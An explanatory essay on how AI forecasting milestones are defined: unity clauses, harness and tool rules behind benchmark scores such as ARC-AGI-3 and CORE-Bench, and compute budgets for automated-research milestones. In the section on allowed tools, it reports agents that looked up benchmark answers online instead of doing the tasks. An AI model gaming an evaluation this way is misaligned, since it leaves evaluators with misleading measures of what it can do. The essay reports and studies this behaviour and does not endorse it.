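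Other users think the general-AI question is too easy even with a unity clause. The probability of Yes is 76% in a tiny Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak*. Its creator worries that a rigid model that can't develop new abilities for itself could meet the criteria.

Some forecasters may not have read the criteria, which makes the combined estimate harder to interpret. If some imagine a single mind and others imagine any product with one login, the median date may not represent either group's view of the milestone.

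### Four tests of unity

"Unified" could refer to at least four properties, and a judge can test for each of them:

- *Same weights*: one trained set of weights does every task.
- *Same configuration*: nobody changes the version, settings, prompts or tools between tasks, though the software may make automatic choices.
- *Shared memory*: what happens during one task is available to the system during the next.
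- *Explanation*: the system can explain its reasoning on one task and report its progress on another, as in the Metaculus clause.

The table applies them to the bundle of narrow programs and to five harder cases.

| Case | Same weights | Same configuration | Shared memory | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four narrow programs and a script that picks one | No | Yes | No | Only if a chatbot does the talking |
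| Router that picks among general models | No | Yes | Yes, if they all receive the same transcript | Yes |
| Mixture-of-experts network | Yes | Yes | Yes, within one conversation | Yes |
| Parallel copies with merged answers | Yes | Yes | Only after the merge | Usually |
| Model that calls a specialist model | No | Yes | In the main model | For the call, but perhaps not for the specialist's work |
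| Separate speech or robot models | No | Yes | In the model that plans | For the plan, but perhaps not for the movements |

Every case passes the same-configuration test, even the bundle that Metaculus wants to exclude. The test is still useful because a company might announce the best SAT score from one version of its model and the best game score from another, when no customer could use a single product that does both.

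#### A router

A router is a program that sends each request to one of several models. The models have different weights, so any product with a router fails the same-weights test. That test is too strict if the models are all general and the router divides requests only by difficulty, sending easy questions to a cheaper model to save money. But if the router divides requests by subject, sending maths to a maths program and games to a game program, the product is just a bundle of separate programs with a better script for choosing between them.

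The explanation test may not distinguish the two kinds of router. If the maths program writes out its steps, a chatbot can read them and explain an answer it didn't work out. It can also watch the game screen and report that the character has a key and is standing by a ladder, without playing the game itself. To find out whether the system that talks also plays, a judge could ask it to change tactics, such as by going left at the next ladder, and see whether it does.

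#### A mixture-of-experts network

In a mixture-of-experts network, some layers contain several blocks of weights, called experts, and a small gate selects a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). The experts are parts of one network, not separate specialists as the name suggests. Training adjusts them together with the gate, and one expert can't do an SAT problem alone.

A mixture-of-experts network should count as one model, even though it uses different weights for different tasks. It also uses different weights within a single sentence, so if using different weights made it several systems, it would be several systems even while processing one sentence. Suppose that a layer has eight experts and, for simplicity, that the gate chooses two at random for each token. Of the 28 possible pairs, 15 share no expert with the pair chosen for the previous token, so neighbouring tokens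 would use entirely different experts in that layer more than half the time.

#### Parallel copies with merged answers

Some products run several copies of a model on the same question, then merge their answers or choose among them. The copies have the same weights and the customer receives one answer, but the copies can't access each other's work while they run. If a final copy reads all the drafts and writes the answer, it can explain why it chose one draft over the others. If the product takes a majority vote, each copy can explain only its own answer, although the reason for the final choice is easy to state.

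A unity clause alone doesn't exclude such a product. For programming problems, the general-AI question on Manifold also requires "top-1" accuracy, which scores one answer per problem instead of the best of several ("top-k"). If a product generates sixteen answers internally and returns one, a judge could count either sixteen attempts by the model or one by the product. Counting one seems fairer if the product chooses without access to the correct solutions, because a customer would get the same result. This still allows extra computing, so a forecaster who wants to limit that needs a budget clause.

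#### A model that calls a specialist model

Suppose a general model is asked to play Montezuma's Revenge and starts a separate program trained on that game. This combination fails the same-weights test, but so does a general model that uses a small translation model to read a menu. Both would probably pass the explanation test.

A judge could instead remove the general model and see what the specialist can do alone. The game program would still explore all 24 rooms, so it met the criterion by itself, and the general model only decided to start it. The translation model alone couldn't plan the dinner that the menu was needed for. The Metaculus clause seems intended to exclude the game program but not the translation model. Whether a milestone should allow such tools at all is a separate choice.

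#### Separate models for speech or robots

The question on general AI combines audio with physical assembly, so this case is hard to avoid. One product might use a model to turn speech into text, a language model to compose a reply and a third model to read the reply aloud. The language model would never receive the sound itself. A judge in the Turing test could exploit this by sending a recording of a door slamming and asking whether the person who left was angry.

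In the model car task, a language model might plan the steps while another model controls the robot's hands. One user of the Manifold market on weak AGI suggested that ChatGPT with access to a robot's controls might already qualify. Another, who works on language technology, replied that the language model wouldn't know what does and doesn't work in a robot, so it wouldn't understand why an attempt had failed.

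That reply suggests a stricter version of the explanation test, in which a judge gives the robot a wheel that doesn't fit and asks the system what went wrong. If the system notices that the axle is too thick and corrects its plan, the planning model and the control model are exchanging useful information. If it only reports that step 14 is complete, they aren't. The same-weights test can't detect this difference because the system would fail it in both cases.

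### A worked example: GPT-5 in ChatGPT

GPT-5 is a good example because OpenAI described its parts when it launched the model in August 2025, though OpenAI has released newer models since. The launch announcement called GPT-5 "a unified system", with a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones and a router that chose between them. The router chose based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the need for tools and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". When customers reached their usage limit, smaller versions of the models took over.

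Suppose a judge gives GPT-5 in its automatic mode the four tasks for weakly general AI, with added software that shows it the game screen and sends its moves to the game.

The system does not meet a requirement that the same weights handle every task, because the router might send a Winograd schema to the fast model and a page of SAT maths to the reasoning model. The judge could avoid this by selecting the reasoning model for everything, but would then be testing a different product from the one most customers used.

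The product meets the same-configuration requirement if the judge leaves it in automatic mode and stays below the usage limit. Otherwise, a smaller model might do part of the test without the judge choosing it. The router could also change during the test, because OpenAI kept training it on data such as how often customers switched models. A hundred hours of Montezuma's Revenge at four hours a day takes 25 days, which is long enough for an update.

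The two models partly share a memory. Within a conversation, both work from the same transcript, so the fast model can refer to an answer that the reasoning model gave. Between conversations, ChatGPT can use saved notes and earlier chats if the customer has switched on its memory. But this memory is a record of text, and Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 0% for storing new long-term memories. ChatGPT might recall that it died in the third room of a game and still play no better there.

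GPT-5 meets the explanation requirement, since it can explain an SAT answer step by step and describe a screenshot of the game. If the reasoning model gave the answer and the router sends the follow-up question to the fast model, the explanation comes from a model that didn't solve the problem. This should still count because the Metaculus clause is about the system.

A judge who applies the Metaculus wording should accept GPT-5 as unified, because both of its models handle many kinds of tasks and the router doesn't assign each subject to a different specialist. To count as weakly general, GPT-5 would still have to pass the four tasks, including learning Montezuma's Revenge. If its developers got it to pass by adding a program trained on that game, the system would no longer be unified in the sense Metaculus intended.

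GPT-5 Pro, a more expensive option, used parallel computing to work on hard questions. A judge should reach the same verdict on whether it is one unified system, but would also have to decide whether an answer chosen from several internal attempts counts as a top-1 answer.

### A clause that outsiders can check

An outsider usually can't inspect a product's weights or count the models behind it. Developers can also change these without telling anyone. A clause that depends on the same-weights test would leave the decision to the company that made the product, and it would exclude harmless routers. The following version relies only on what a tester with an ordinary customer account can see:

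> One version of one product must do all the tasks. The tester uses a single account and changes no settings, prompts or tools between tasks. The product may contain any number of models or copies, but it must return one answer to each request, and the tester may not choose among answers. The tester randomizes the order of the tasks and, for each listed task, adds a similar one that has the same pass mark and that the developer did not know in advance. After the last task, the tester asks the product ten multiple-choice questions, each with four options, about what it did in earlier tasks and why. The tester writes these questions from the test records, and the product must answer at least eight correctly.

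The surprise tasks are the most important part. A program trained only on Montezuma's Revenge would fail when the tester chose a different game, whether it was a separate program or part of a larger network. The Metaculus clause doesn't address the critics' example of a model trained for the test, but the surprise tasks do. The ten questions replace an open-ended conversation, in which a fluent but false explanation can impress a judge. A product that guessed at random would get at least eight right about once in 2,400 attempts.

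This clause takes longer to apply, since a second game could require another 100 hours of play. A bundle of several hundred narrow programs would also satisfy it if the bundle could handle whatever the tester chose. The tester would have no way to tell such a bundle from a general system, and a forecaster interested in what AI can do would have little reason to exclude it, though someone who thinks AGI must be a single mind would object.

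Finally, the question should name its judges and their replacements before forecasting starts. The Metaculus author chooses the experts only after a dispute has begun, when everyone already knows which product is at issue.

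## Deciding which tools and harness are allowed

A judge who requires one unified system still has to decide what software may surround its model. GPT-6 Astra scored 54.8% on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in one harness and 99.9% in another, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a September 2026 post by ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test. Both scores came from the same model at the same reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much it thinks before it acts.

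### How a harness turns a model into an agent

A model by itself receives text or images and produces text. It can't open a file, and it knows about an earlier request only if someone sends it the earlier exchange again. A harness supplies what is missing by running a loop. Suppose the task is to reproduce the results of a scientific paper from its code:

1. The harness assembles the input: standing instructions, the task and a list of actions that the model may request, such as running a command.
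2. The model replies with a request, perhaps to install a missing library.
3. The harness checks that it allows this action and carries it out.
4. The harness adds the result to the record of the run, perhaps keeping only the last fifty lines of a long error message, and sends the record back to the model.
5. If the record outgrows the model's input limit, the harness drops the oldest part or has the model summarise it.
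6. The loop repeats until the model submits an answer or the budget runs out.

A bad choice at any step can make a capable model fail. For example, if line 12 of a 300-line error message names the missing library, a harness that keeps only the last fifty lines removes that name, and the model has to guess it.

Harnesses differ in how much they add. METR (2026) describes two that it uses for most of its own tests. ReAct is roughly the loop above. Triframe does much more at step 2. One copy of the model suggests a strategy, several others propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. The harness then carries out only the highest-rated proposal.

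Zhu and Cai separate three ways such a system can improve. The model can choose better actions, the harness can offer it more actions, or the approvals, checks and recovery from mistakes can become more dependable. An announcement that "AI can now manage your calendar" may reflect only the second kind of improvement, if somebody just connected an old model to a calendar.

### Experiments with a fixed model

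A better harness raises some models' scores more than others, so a score can't be split into separate contributions from the model and the harness. The best evidence for this comes from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, for which Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, 21,730 runs in all, for about $40,000. Their shared software launches the tests, records the costs, and accepts any harness that can take in a task and return an answer. They found that earlier researchers had tried four or more of these models in the same harness on only two of the nine benchmarks.

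The data have since grown. *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, an analysis from October 2026, covers 29,923 runs with 54 models and 13 harnesses. But agent tests are expensive, and many combinations of model, harness and benchmark have no results, so analysts can only partly separate the model's effect from the harness's.

#### CORE-Bench

One of the nine benchmarks, CORE-Bench, tests whether an agent can reproduce a published paper's results. In the hard version, the agent gets only the paper's code and has to install the libraries, run everything and answer questions about the output. The leaderboard's team built a harness for it, CORE-Agent, that works with models from any company. In late 2025 the researcher Nicholas Carlini told them that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better in a harness using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, than in CORE-Agent. The team checked this over three days and reported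 the results in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The exact percentages below are from the leaderboard's table, *CORE-Bench Hard*.

| Model | In CORE-Agent | In Claude Code | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% | −8.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | 46.7% | +13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4% | 62.2% | +17.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% | +35.6 |

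Opus 4.1 was the best of the four models in CORE-Agent and the worst in Claude Code. Each score comes from a single run of 45 tasks, so the four tasks Opus 4.1 lost in Claude Code could easily be chance. Opus 4.5 gained 16 tasks, which is too many to be chance, and its cost fell by about half, from $169 to $87. Opus 4.5 scored only 33.3% in a third harness, the leaderboard's general-purpose agent, according to the leaderboard's page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*.

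The team doesn't know why the gap was so large for Opus 4.5. One of its guesses is that Anthropic tuned its newer models to work well with Claude Code. Another is that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones.

The team had planned to open a second, private set of papers once an agent passed 80%. Opus 4.5 scored far below that in CORE-Agent and just below it in Claude Code. The team then checked the Claude Code answers by hand, accepted eight that the automatic grader had wrongly marked as failures, and removed an impossible task. This raised the Claude Code score to 95%, so the team declared the benchmark solved and opened the private set. With the same corrections, including all eight tasks, the CORE-Agent score would have been 27 out of 44, or 61%, still below the threshold.

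#### METR's time horizons

METR found that a similar change had almost no effect on its main measure, the time horizon. This is the length of task that an AI completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a person would need. Critics suspected that METR's general harnesses were holding models back, because companies put so much work into their own. METR therefore ran Opus 4.5 in both ReAct and Claude Code, and GPT-5 in both Triframe and OpenAI's Codex.

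METR resampled its results at random many times, a method called bootstrapping, to see how much they depended on chance. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

METR gave each model the same number of tokens in both harnesses, 8 million for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. The limit might have been unfair to a harness that uses more tokens, so METR also tried Claude Code with 32 million, and the result barely changed. METR admits that its versions of the commercial harnesses were rough, and that OpenAI's special Codex model might have used Codex better than GPT-5 did.

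METR's transcripts suggest a reason for the lack of improvement. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its run by reporting to a user and offering to save the changes. Companies build these harnesses for people who check in on the work, but METR's tasks have no such user.

The two Opus 4.5 results are compatible if a harness matters mostly when it restricts the model. ReAct restricts it very little, so Claude Code had little to improve, whereas CORE-Agent may have restricted it more. This is a guess from two experiments on different tasks. Still, a judge who finds a small gap between two harnesses on one test can't assume the gap will be small on another.

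### Memory settings on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and has to work out the controls and the goal by trial and error. People with no preparation can solve every game. In March 2026 the best AI models scored below 1%.

The scoring rewards economy. If a good human player finishes a level in h actions and the AI needs a actions, the AI's score for that level is

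min(1.15, h/a)²

so an AI that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 gets 1%. Later levels of a game count for more than early ones. Only moves in the game count as actions, not reasoning or tool calls. A harness that lets a model rehearse its moves in a simulation can therefore raise the score without using up any actions.

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the games that ARC Prize keeps for testing companies' models, and 13.3% on the public ones. OpenAI examined the runs and found that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of dropping messages, used compaction, in which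 the model summarises a long record and continues from the summary. The public score rose to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for retaining reasoning and compacting long records.

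| Astra's reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

The adapter also cost less at every level because the model finished the games in fewer steps and didn't have to repeat its thinking. Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with reasoning switched off, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

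OpenAI announced in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, that Astra "saturates" the benchmark with a score of 99.9%. Many news reports compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but TNW, which had also made the comparison, pointed out that the two scores came from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large increase for two models released months apart.

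The gap has not closed since. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports figures that ARC Prize released on December 4. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% without one, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% without. In the Standard harness, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 beat both with 81.2%. A bet on which company's model is best at these games could therefore go to OpenAI or Anthropic, depending on which harness the bet specifies.

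### Three rules for the harness

Someone who writes a milestone can choose between three rules.

The first is to use **one fixed harness for every model**. This keeps the interface the same, but any harness suits some models better than others. A harness that discards reasoning handicaps a model trained to use its earlier reasoning, and CORE-Agent seems to have handicapped Opus 4.5. The leaderboard's designers had assumed they could swap models in and out of a harness without much trouble, but they now doubt it.

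The second option is to allow **the best harness that anyone can build**. The score then estimates how far the model can be pushed, as a safety threshold requires. That estimate is only a minimum, and a better harness can raise it without any change to the model. Opus 4.5 went from 42% to 78% on CORE-Bench within about two weeks of its first result. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, cleared every level in a harness that Nvidia built. Under this rule, a milestone may date from the release of a harness.

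The third is to test each model in **its developer's own harness**. The score measures what a customer gets, and developers know how to set up their own models. But models from different companies are then tested under different conditions, and a company can choose the conditions that favor its model. The leaderboard's team adds that companies can train a model to fit their harness, which makes it harder for outsiders to build a competitive harness.

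For a milestone about jobs, the rule should allow any harness but count the cost of building it, because an employer can buy a product as it comes or pay engineers to adapt it. If a harness for insurance claims costs €200,000 and a thousand insurers use it, each pays €200. If it works only with one insurer's forms, that insurer pays the full €200,000, and keeping its clerks may still be cheaper.

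Whichever rule applies should also list the allowed tools. Web access is the tool most likely to spoil a result. Kapoor and colleagues had an AI model read agents' logs and found agents that searched for the benchmark on the website Hugging Face and looked up the answers instead of doing the tasks. ARC Prize turns off code execution and other tools by default and never enables web search, partly because a search could leak its private games.

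An outsider can't fully check that a model used no tools. The ARC Prize Foundation concedes in its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), that a model reached through a company's servers might be using tools there. Unless the developer states what runs on its servers, "no tools" can only mean that the tester supplied none.

### ARC Prize's rules on purpose-built harnesses

Under the Foundation's original rule, in the April 2026 version of the *ARC-AGI-3* report, every model got the same short prompt and no tools, and the official leaderboard excluded any harness made for the test. The report describes two kinds of harness that the Foundation wanted to keep out. One is built by people who have seen the games they then test it on. The other is built for games of this type in general, with strategies for them written in.

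OpenAI's July result was hard to classify under this rule because it used retained reasoning and compaction, which fit neither description. OpenAI uses both in ChatGPT and Codex. According to The Decoder, François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize and devised its tests, considers general-purpose settings acceptable if nobody developed them for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer can use them. Letting companies use different settings could make comparisons unequal, but Chollet accepts that as long as the settings and costs are clear.

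Under its current testing policy, ARC Prize may report a model's score in the Standard harness, the Provider Adapter harness or both, always with a label. Purpose-built harnesses go on a separate Community Leaderboard, where ARC Prize reviews entries lightly and doesn't verify them by default. It may verify an exceptional entry if the entry is open source, runs within twelve hours and costs no more than $10,000. The $10,000 limit also applies to tests of companies' models, although every Astra run in the table above cost more.

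This amounts to using the first rule alongside a restricted form of the third. The Community Leaderboard accepts scores obtained under the second rule, but the April report cautions against treating those scores as evidence of progress towards AGI.

### The author's intelligence in the harness

The case against purpose-built harnesses goes back to Chollet's 2019 paper "On the Measure of Intelligence", which proposed measuring general intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills instead of by how well it performs a particular task. On that view, a high score means little until one knows who acquired the skill. If a programmer studies a game for a week and writes its rules into the harness, the programmer acquired the skill, and the model only carries out the instructions.

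The Foundation published a deliberately extreme example of this, a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying the moves of human players. No one would call that software intelligent. Most purpose-built harnesses fall somewhere between it and a plain loop, and the score alone doesn't show where.

The Foundation also hired researchers to build general harnesses using three of the public games, then tested these on the other public games, which the researchers hadn't seen. With the model held fixed, results were either very good or very bad. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% alone and 97.1% in a harness from Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% with and without the harness. The *ARC-AGI-3* report concludes that success with such harnesses doesn't carry over to unseen games. But its own example is mixed, because neither of these games was among the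 three the researchers worked from, and the Duke harness succeeded on one and failed on the other.

#### People use tools too

One reply is that people don't think less of an accountant for using a spreadsheet. Humans in the ARC tests could also remember their reasoning between moves, which the models at first could not. A harness that retains reasoning only gives the model the same ability.

This reply works for general tools, but less well for tools that contain the solution. An accountant with a spreadsheet still has to understand the accounts, but one who copies a colleague's finished workbook doesn't. The Foundation's human testers solved the games without external tools, training or advice on strategy. If a model needs somebody to prepare a special tool for each new kind of game, it still lacks something these people had.

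#### Harnesses that models write

The other reply is that a harness need not contain any person's insight if the model writes it. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, tested this on ARC-AGI-3. Each model used a fixed set of coding tools to build its own complete harness. The model then played five games through the harness and rewrote the whole code, twice.

They did this 27 times, and the results ranged from zero to nearly perfect. So some models can build a very good harness without a person's help. Revisions were less reliable, since a harness that played well could get worse when the model rewrote it, or improve only on the practice games. Systems that people steered still did better.

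An agent that keeps revising its harness also gets more attempts and more computing, either of which could explain a higher score. To separate these effects, a second study, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026), compares three versions of a harness called VISTA on the 25 public games. The first stays fixed while the agent keeps trying. The second lets the agent change what it stores in memory, and the third also lets it change its skills and tools. The study reports clear benefits from letting the harness evolve, but because the games were public, it doesn't show how much of the benefit would carry over to new ones.

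Some of what a harness used to provide is also moving into the models. ARC Prize observed that Astra wrote down the rules of each game as logical statements and made up its own shorthand to track what was happening. In July, engineers had been building that kind of method into harnesses by hand. The *ARC-AGI-3* report expects this to continue and cites step-by-step reasoning as an earlier example. It began as a prompting technique that outside researchers applied to GPT-3, and OpenAI built it into its o1 model a few years later.

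Chollet's objection is therefore strongest against harnesses that people write for a particular test. It is weaker against those that a model writes for itself during the test, because they are part of what the system learned. It would be odd to reject a model's own notes just because it wrote them as code.

### Testing a harness on tasks its author hasn't seen

Since nobody can measure directly how much of its author's insight a harness contains, a judge needs an indirect test. A reasonable one is whether the same harness also helps on tasks that its author had not seen. The judge freezes the harness, chooses new tasks and runs the same model on them twice, in the harness and in a plain loop like ReAct. The useful figure is the share of the gain that carries over:

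(gain from the harness on new tasks) / (gain from the harness on the author's tasks)

Suppose a harness raises a model's score from 20% to 90% on the tasks its author worked with, but from 20% to 34% on new ones. Only 14 of the 70 points gained, or a fifth, carry over to new tasks. The rest probably came from the author's knowledge of the original tasks.

ARC Prize already applies a simpler version of this test. It verifies an ARC-AGI-3 entry only if the entry's scores on public and private games are within 15 points of each other. To interpret that gap, we need to know how hard the two sets are. The Foundation's April report described the public games as easier than the private ones, but its current policy describes the public games as harder than those used for verification. Comparing gains over the plain loop is safer because the difference in difficulty affects the plain loop's scores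 too.

The judge needs many new tasks to tell whether a harness carries over. Someone who tried the Duke harness on only one of the two games would conclude either that it carried over completely, if they chose the first, or that it was useless, if they chose the second.

How new the tasks have to be depends on the milestone. For "AI can play unfamiliar puzzle games", new games of the same kind are enough. For a claim about general intelligence, the harness should also help with very different tasks, such as reproducing a paper. Retained reasoning and compaction meet this standard because they already run in products that do many kinds of work, but a list of strategies for grid puzzles does not meet it.

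### A worked example: GPT-5.6 Sol and the average player

Suppose that in July 2026 a forecaster had to decide whether GPT-5.6 Sol could play the public ARC-AGI-3 games as well as an average person. OpenAI estimated from the Foundation's logs that the average human tester scored 48% on them, so that is the threshold.

Two of the three scores come from OpenAI's post. The third comes from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues. Their harness, Schema, makes the model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against what has happened so far and plan its moves inside it. The benchmark counts only actions taken in the real game, so this planning doesn't add to the count.

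| Rule | Harness | Score | At least 48%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed harness | ARC Prize's official harness | 13.3% | No |
| Developer's own | Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% | No |
| Best that anyone has built | Schema | 95.35% | Yes |

The forecaster should look at how Zeng and colleagues got their score before answering Yes under the last rule. They reported it themselves, and ARC Prize did not verify it. They ran every game at a lower reasoning effort, reran those that scored below 80 at maximum effort, and kept the higher result. Sol therefore had two attempts at its worst games, while human testers were seeing each game for the first time. The second attempts may account for some of the 95%, but a milestone that allows any harness would normally allow them too, unless it has a budget clause.

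If the milestone is about learning unfamiliar games in general, Schema also has to pass the test on unseen games. Its score is for public games, which anyone who builds a harness can study beforehand. In July, nobody yet knew whether that milestone had been reached, although the score showed that this model could be made to play these 25 games well.

A similar result came soon afterwards under the fixed-harness rule. On September 3, Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, on games that ARC Prize doesn't publish. The 48% figure is for the public games, so the comparison is rough, but the choice of rule probably changed the date of this milestone by only a month or two.

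## Milestones reached by many copies, such as automated research

Some milestones involve thousands of agents rather than a single model in a harness. The clearest example is automated AI R&D (research and development), in which AI does the work of building better AI. Forecasters watch this milestone closely because reaching it could make most other milestones arrive sooner.

Forecasters usually define the automated research milestone for a workforce of AI copies. A company that has trained a model can run as many copies as its chips allow, and each copy can work faster than a person and through the night. The copies can also divide the work, as a research department does. Nobody expects one copy to replace a whole department, so a definition based on one copy would miss what forecasters care about.

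Such a definition has to include both the number of copies and their speed. Suppose a project would take one engineer 100 weeks, and 20 of those weeks go to steps that must be done in sequence, so colleagues can split only the other 80. Thirty copies at human speed would need 20 + 80/30 weeks, or almost 23. One copy working at 30 times human speed would need a little over 3 weeks. Thirty copies at 30 times human speed would finish in about five days.

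### Ngo's collective AGI

Ngo (2020), in *AGIs as collectives*, treats such a workforce as a single entity. Ngo expects that even a company that trains only one AGI will copy it many times to get more work done, and will let the copies communicate so that they can share what they learn. Ngo calls the result a *collective AGI* and compares it to humanity. No single human was clever enough to take over the world from the chimpanzees, so it took millions of humans who learned from one another.

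The members of a collective are much alike and may start out identical. Each one is generally intelligent by itself, so it can take any role, and it might have large goals of its own. This differs from Comprehensive AI Services, a proposed future in which many interlinked AIs each do a different kind of task. A collective also differs from a single AGI made of modules, because developers train those modules together on one objective.

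A judge could tell these arrangements apart by removing a part and checking what the system can still do. A single AGI without its memory module is impaired at nearly everything. A set of services that loses its translator can no longer translate. A collective that loses one of its 30,000 copies can still do everything it did before, but very slightly slower.

Ngo thinks a single mind is more efficient than a collective, because training fits its modules closely together. Ngo argues that a person with a brain twice as large would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people working together. A collective is more flexible, because reorganising how its members work together is far easier than redesigning a brain.

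In a comment on *AGIs as collectives*, Donald Hobson doubted that a clean line separates one AI from many, and compared the question to deciding which icy lumps are planets. One test he proposed is to cut every cable between two sets of computers and see whether both sets still pursue goals. The lack of a clean line would be a problem for any milestone that counts agents, as the best-known definition of automated coding does.

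### The superhuman coder

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), part of the research behind the *AI 2027* scenario, defines a *superhuman coder* as a system that lets an AI company use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers. On average, the agents must complete AI research coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, and they must be able to handle work in any researcher's speciality.

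The superhuman coder milestone counts all the agents that a company can run on 5% of its computing. A model that matched the best engineer but needed a tenth of the company's chips to run one copy wouldn't qualify. The 5% limit leaves most of the chips free for the experiments that the agents write code for. People still have a role, because the definition covers coding experiments but not choosing which ones to run. Lifland and Jurkovic expect the first superhuman coder to be at least as good at choosing experiments as the median researcher at a leading company, but they don't require it.

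A related definition in Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast. The numbers are the same, but this milestone leaves no work for human researchers, and the speedup applies to thinking rather than to finishing tasks. An agent that thinks 30 times as fast may still have to wait hours for an experiment to run.

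#### A company with 1,000 engineers

Let E be the number of engineers, C the number of chips the company has, f the share of them it may use, and g the number of chips needed to run one agent at 30 times the best engineer's speed. The AI counts as a superhuman coder if

f × C / g ≥ 30 × E

A company with 1,000 engineers needs 30,000 agents. If it has 600,000 chips (an invented figure), 5% of them is 30,000, so the AI qualifies if each agent needs no more than one chip. Suppose each agent needs exactly one.

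| What changes | Agents the company can run | Speed of each | Superhuman coder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30,000 | 30× | Yes, with nothing to spare |
| Allowed computing falls to 2.5% | 15,000 | 30× | No |
| The agents are half as fast | 30,000 | 15× | No |
| Allowed computing falls to 2.5% and required speed to 15× | 30,000 | 15× | Yes |
| The company buys another 600,000 chips | 60,000 | 30× | Yes, twice over |
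| The company hires another 1,000 engineers | 30,000 | 30× | No, it now needs 60,000 |

Halving the allowed computing leaves 15 agents per engineer, and each agent would have to run on half a chip to restore the original number. If the agents were half as fast, the company could run 60,000 of them with twice the budget and get the same total output, but a bug that takes ten tests in a row to find would still take twice as long to fix.

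Halving both requirements does not change the verdict. An agent that works 30 times as fast as the best engineer can alternate between two tasks, so it can count as two agents that each work 15 times as fast. Hobson's doubt applies here because the same chips doing the same work could count as either 15,000 agents or 30,000.

The last two rows show that the milestone can be reached, or become harder to reach, with no change in the AI. A forecast of a superhuman coder therefore also depends on how many chips the leading company buys and how many engineers it hires.

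The speed requirement is also ambiguous. It concerns how long a task takes, not how fast the agent writes, but the definition doesn't specify whether to count the engineer's nights and weekends. A task that takes the best engineer a 40-hour working week takes 168 hours by the calendar. A thirtieth of that is 80 minutes of working time or 5.6 hours of calendar time. An agent that never stops could meet the calendar version by working about seven times as fast as the engineer.

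Lifland and Jurkovic also estimated the time from AI that codes at a human's cost and speed to AI that meets the requirements for number of copies and speed. At the 2024 pace of progress, Lifland's median was 6.9 months and Jurkovic's was 6, while two professional forecasters together gave 13.5. On these estimates, a forecaster who ignores the budget clause would expect the milestone at least half a year too early.

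### The automated coder

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, now uses an easier milestone, the *automated coder*. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines this as an AI that can replace an AI company's entire coding staff. With 5% of the company's computing and no human coders, the AI would have to do the work as fast as human coders would without AI. The definition doesn't set a number of agents or a speed for each.

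At the company with 1,000 engineers, the 30,000 chips would have to do the work of 1,000 people, so an AI that needed 30 chips to match one engineer at ordinary speed would qualify. The AI in the table qualifies easily, and would still qualify at half the speed or with half the computing. Buying more chips later doesn't bring the milestone closer, because the milestone is defined by what the AI could do in a present-day company.

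The AI Futures Project has since described the automated coder more simply, in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This description has no 5% limit, so a rich company could reach the point by spending much more on computing. It's also hard to judge from outside whether a company has reached it, because the company could have this preference for years without laying anyone off.

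An automated coder leaves people to decide what to research, choose experiments and learn from the results. The project calls skill at these tasks *research taste*. Its next milestone, the *superhuman AI researcher*, makes human researchers unnecessary. This AI must match the research taste of a staff in which everyone is as good as the best researcher, using 1% of the company's computing power, and must also qualify as an automated coder using 5%. The coding share is larger because companies currently use more human labour for coding than for choosing experiments.

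A milestone's definition can also include a computing budget, to separate what an AI can do from how much of it a country can run. The project's milestone for AI that matches top experts requires the ability to automate 95% of US remote jobs, but not all at the same time. The AI only has to be able to do any 10% of them at once, using half of the country's AI computing power. This makes a chip shortage less likely to delay a milestone that is meant to be about ability.

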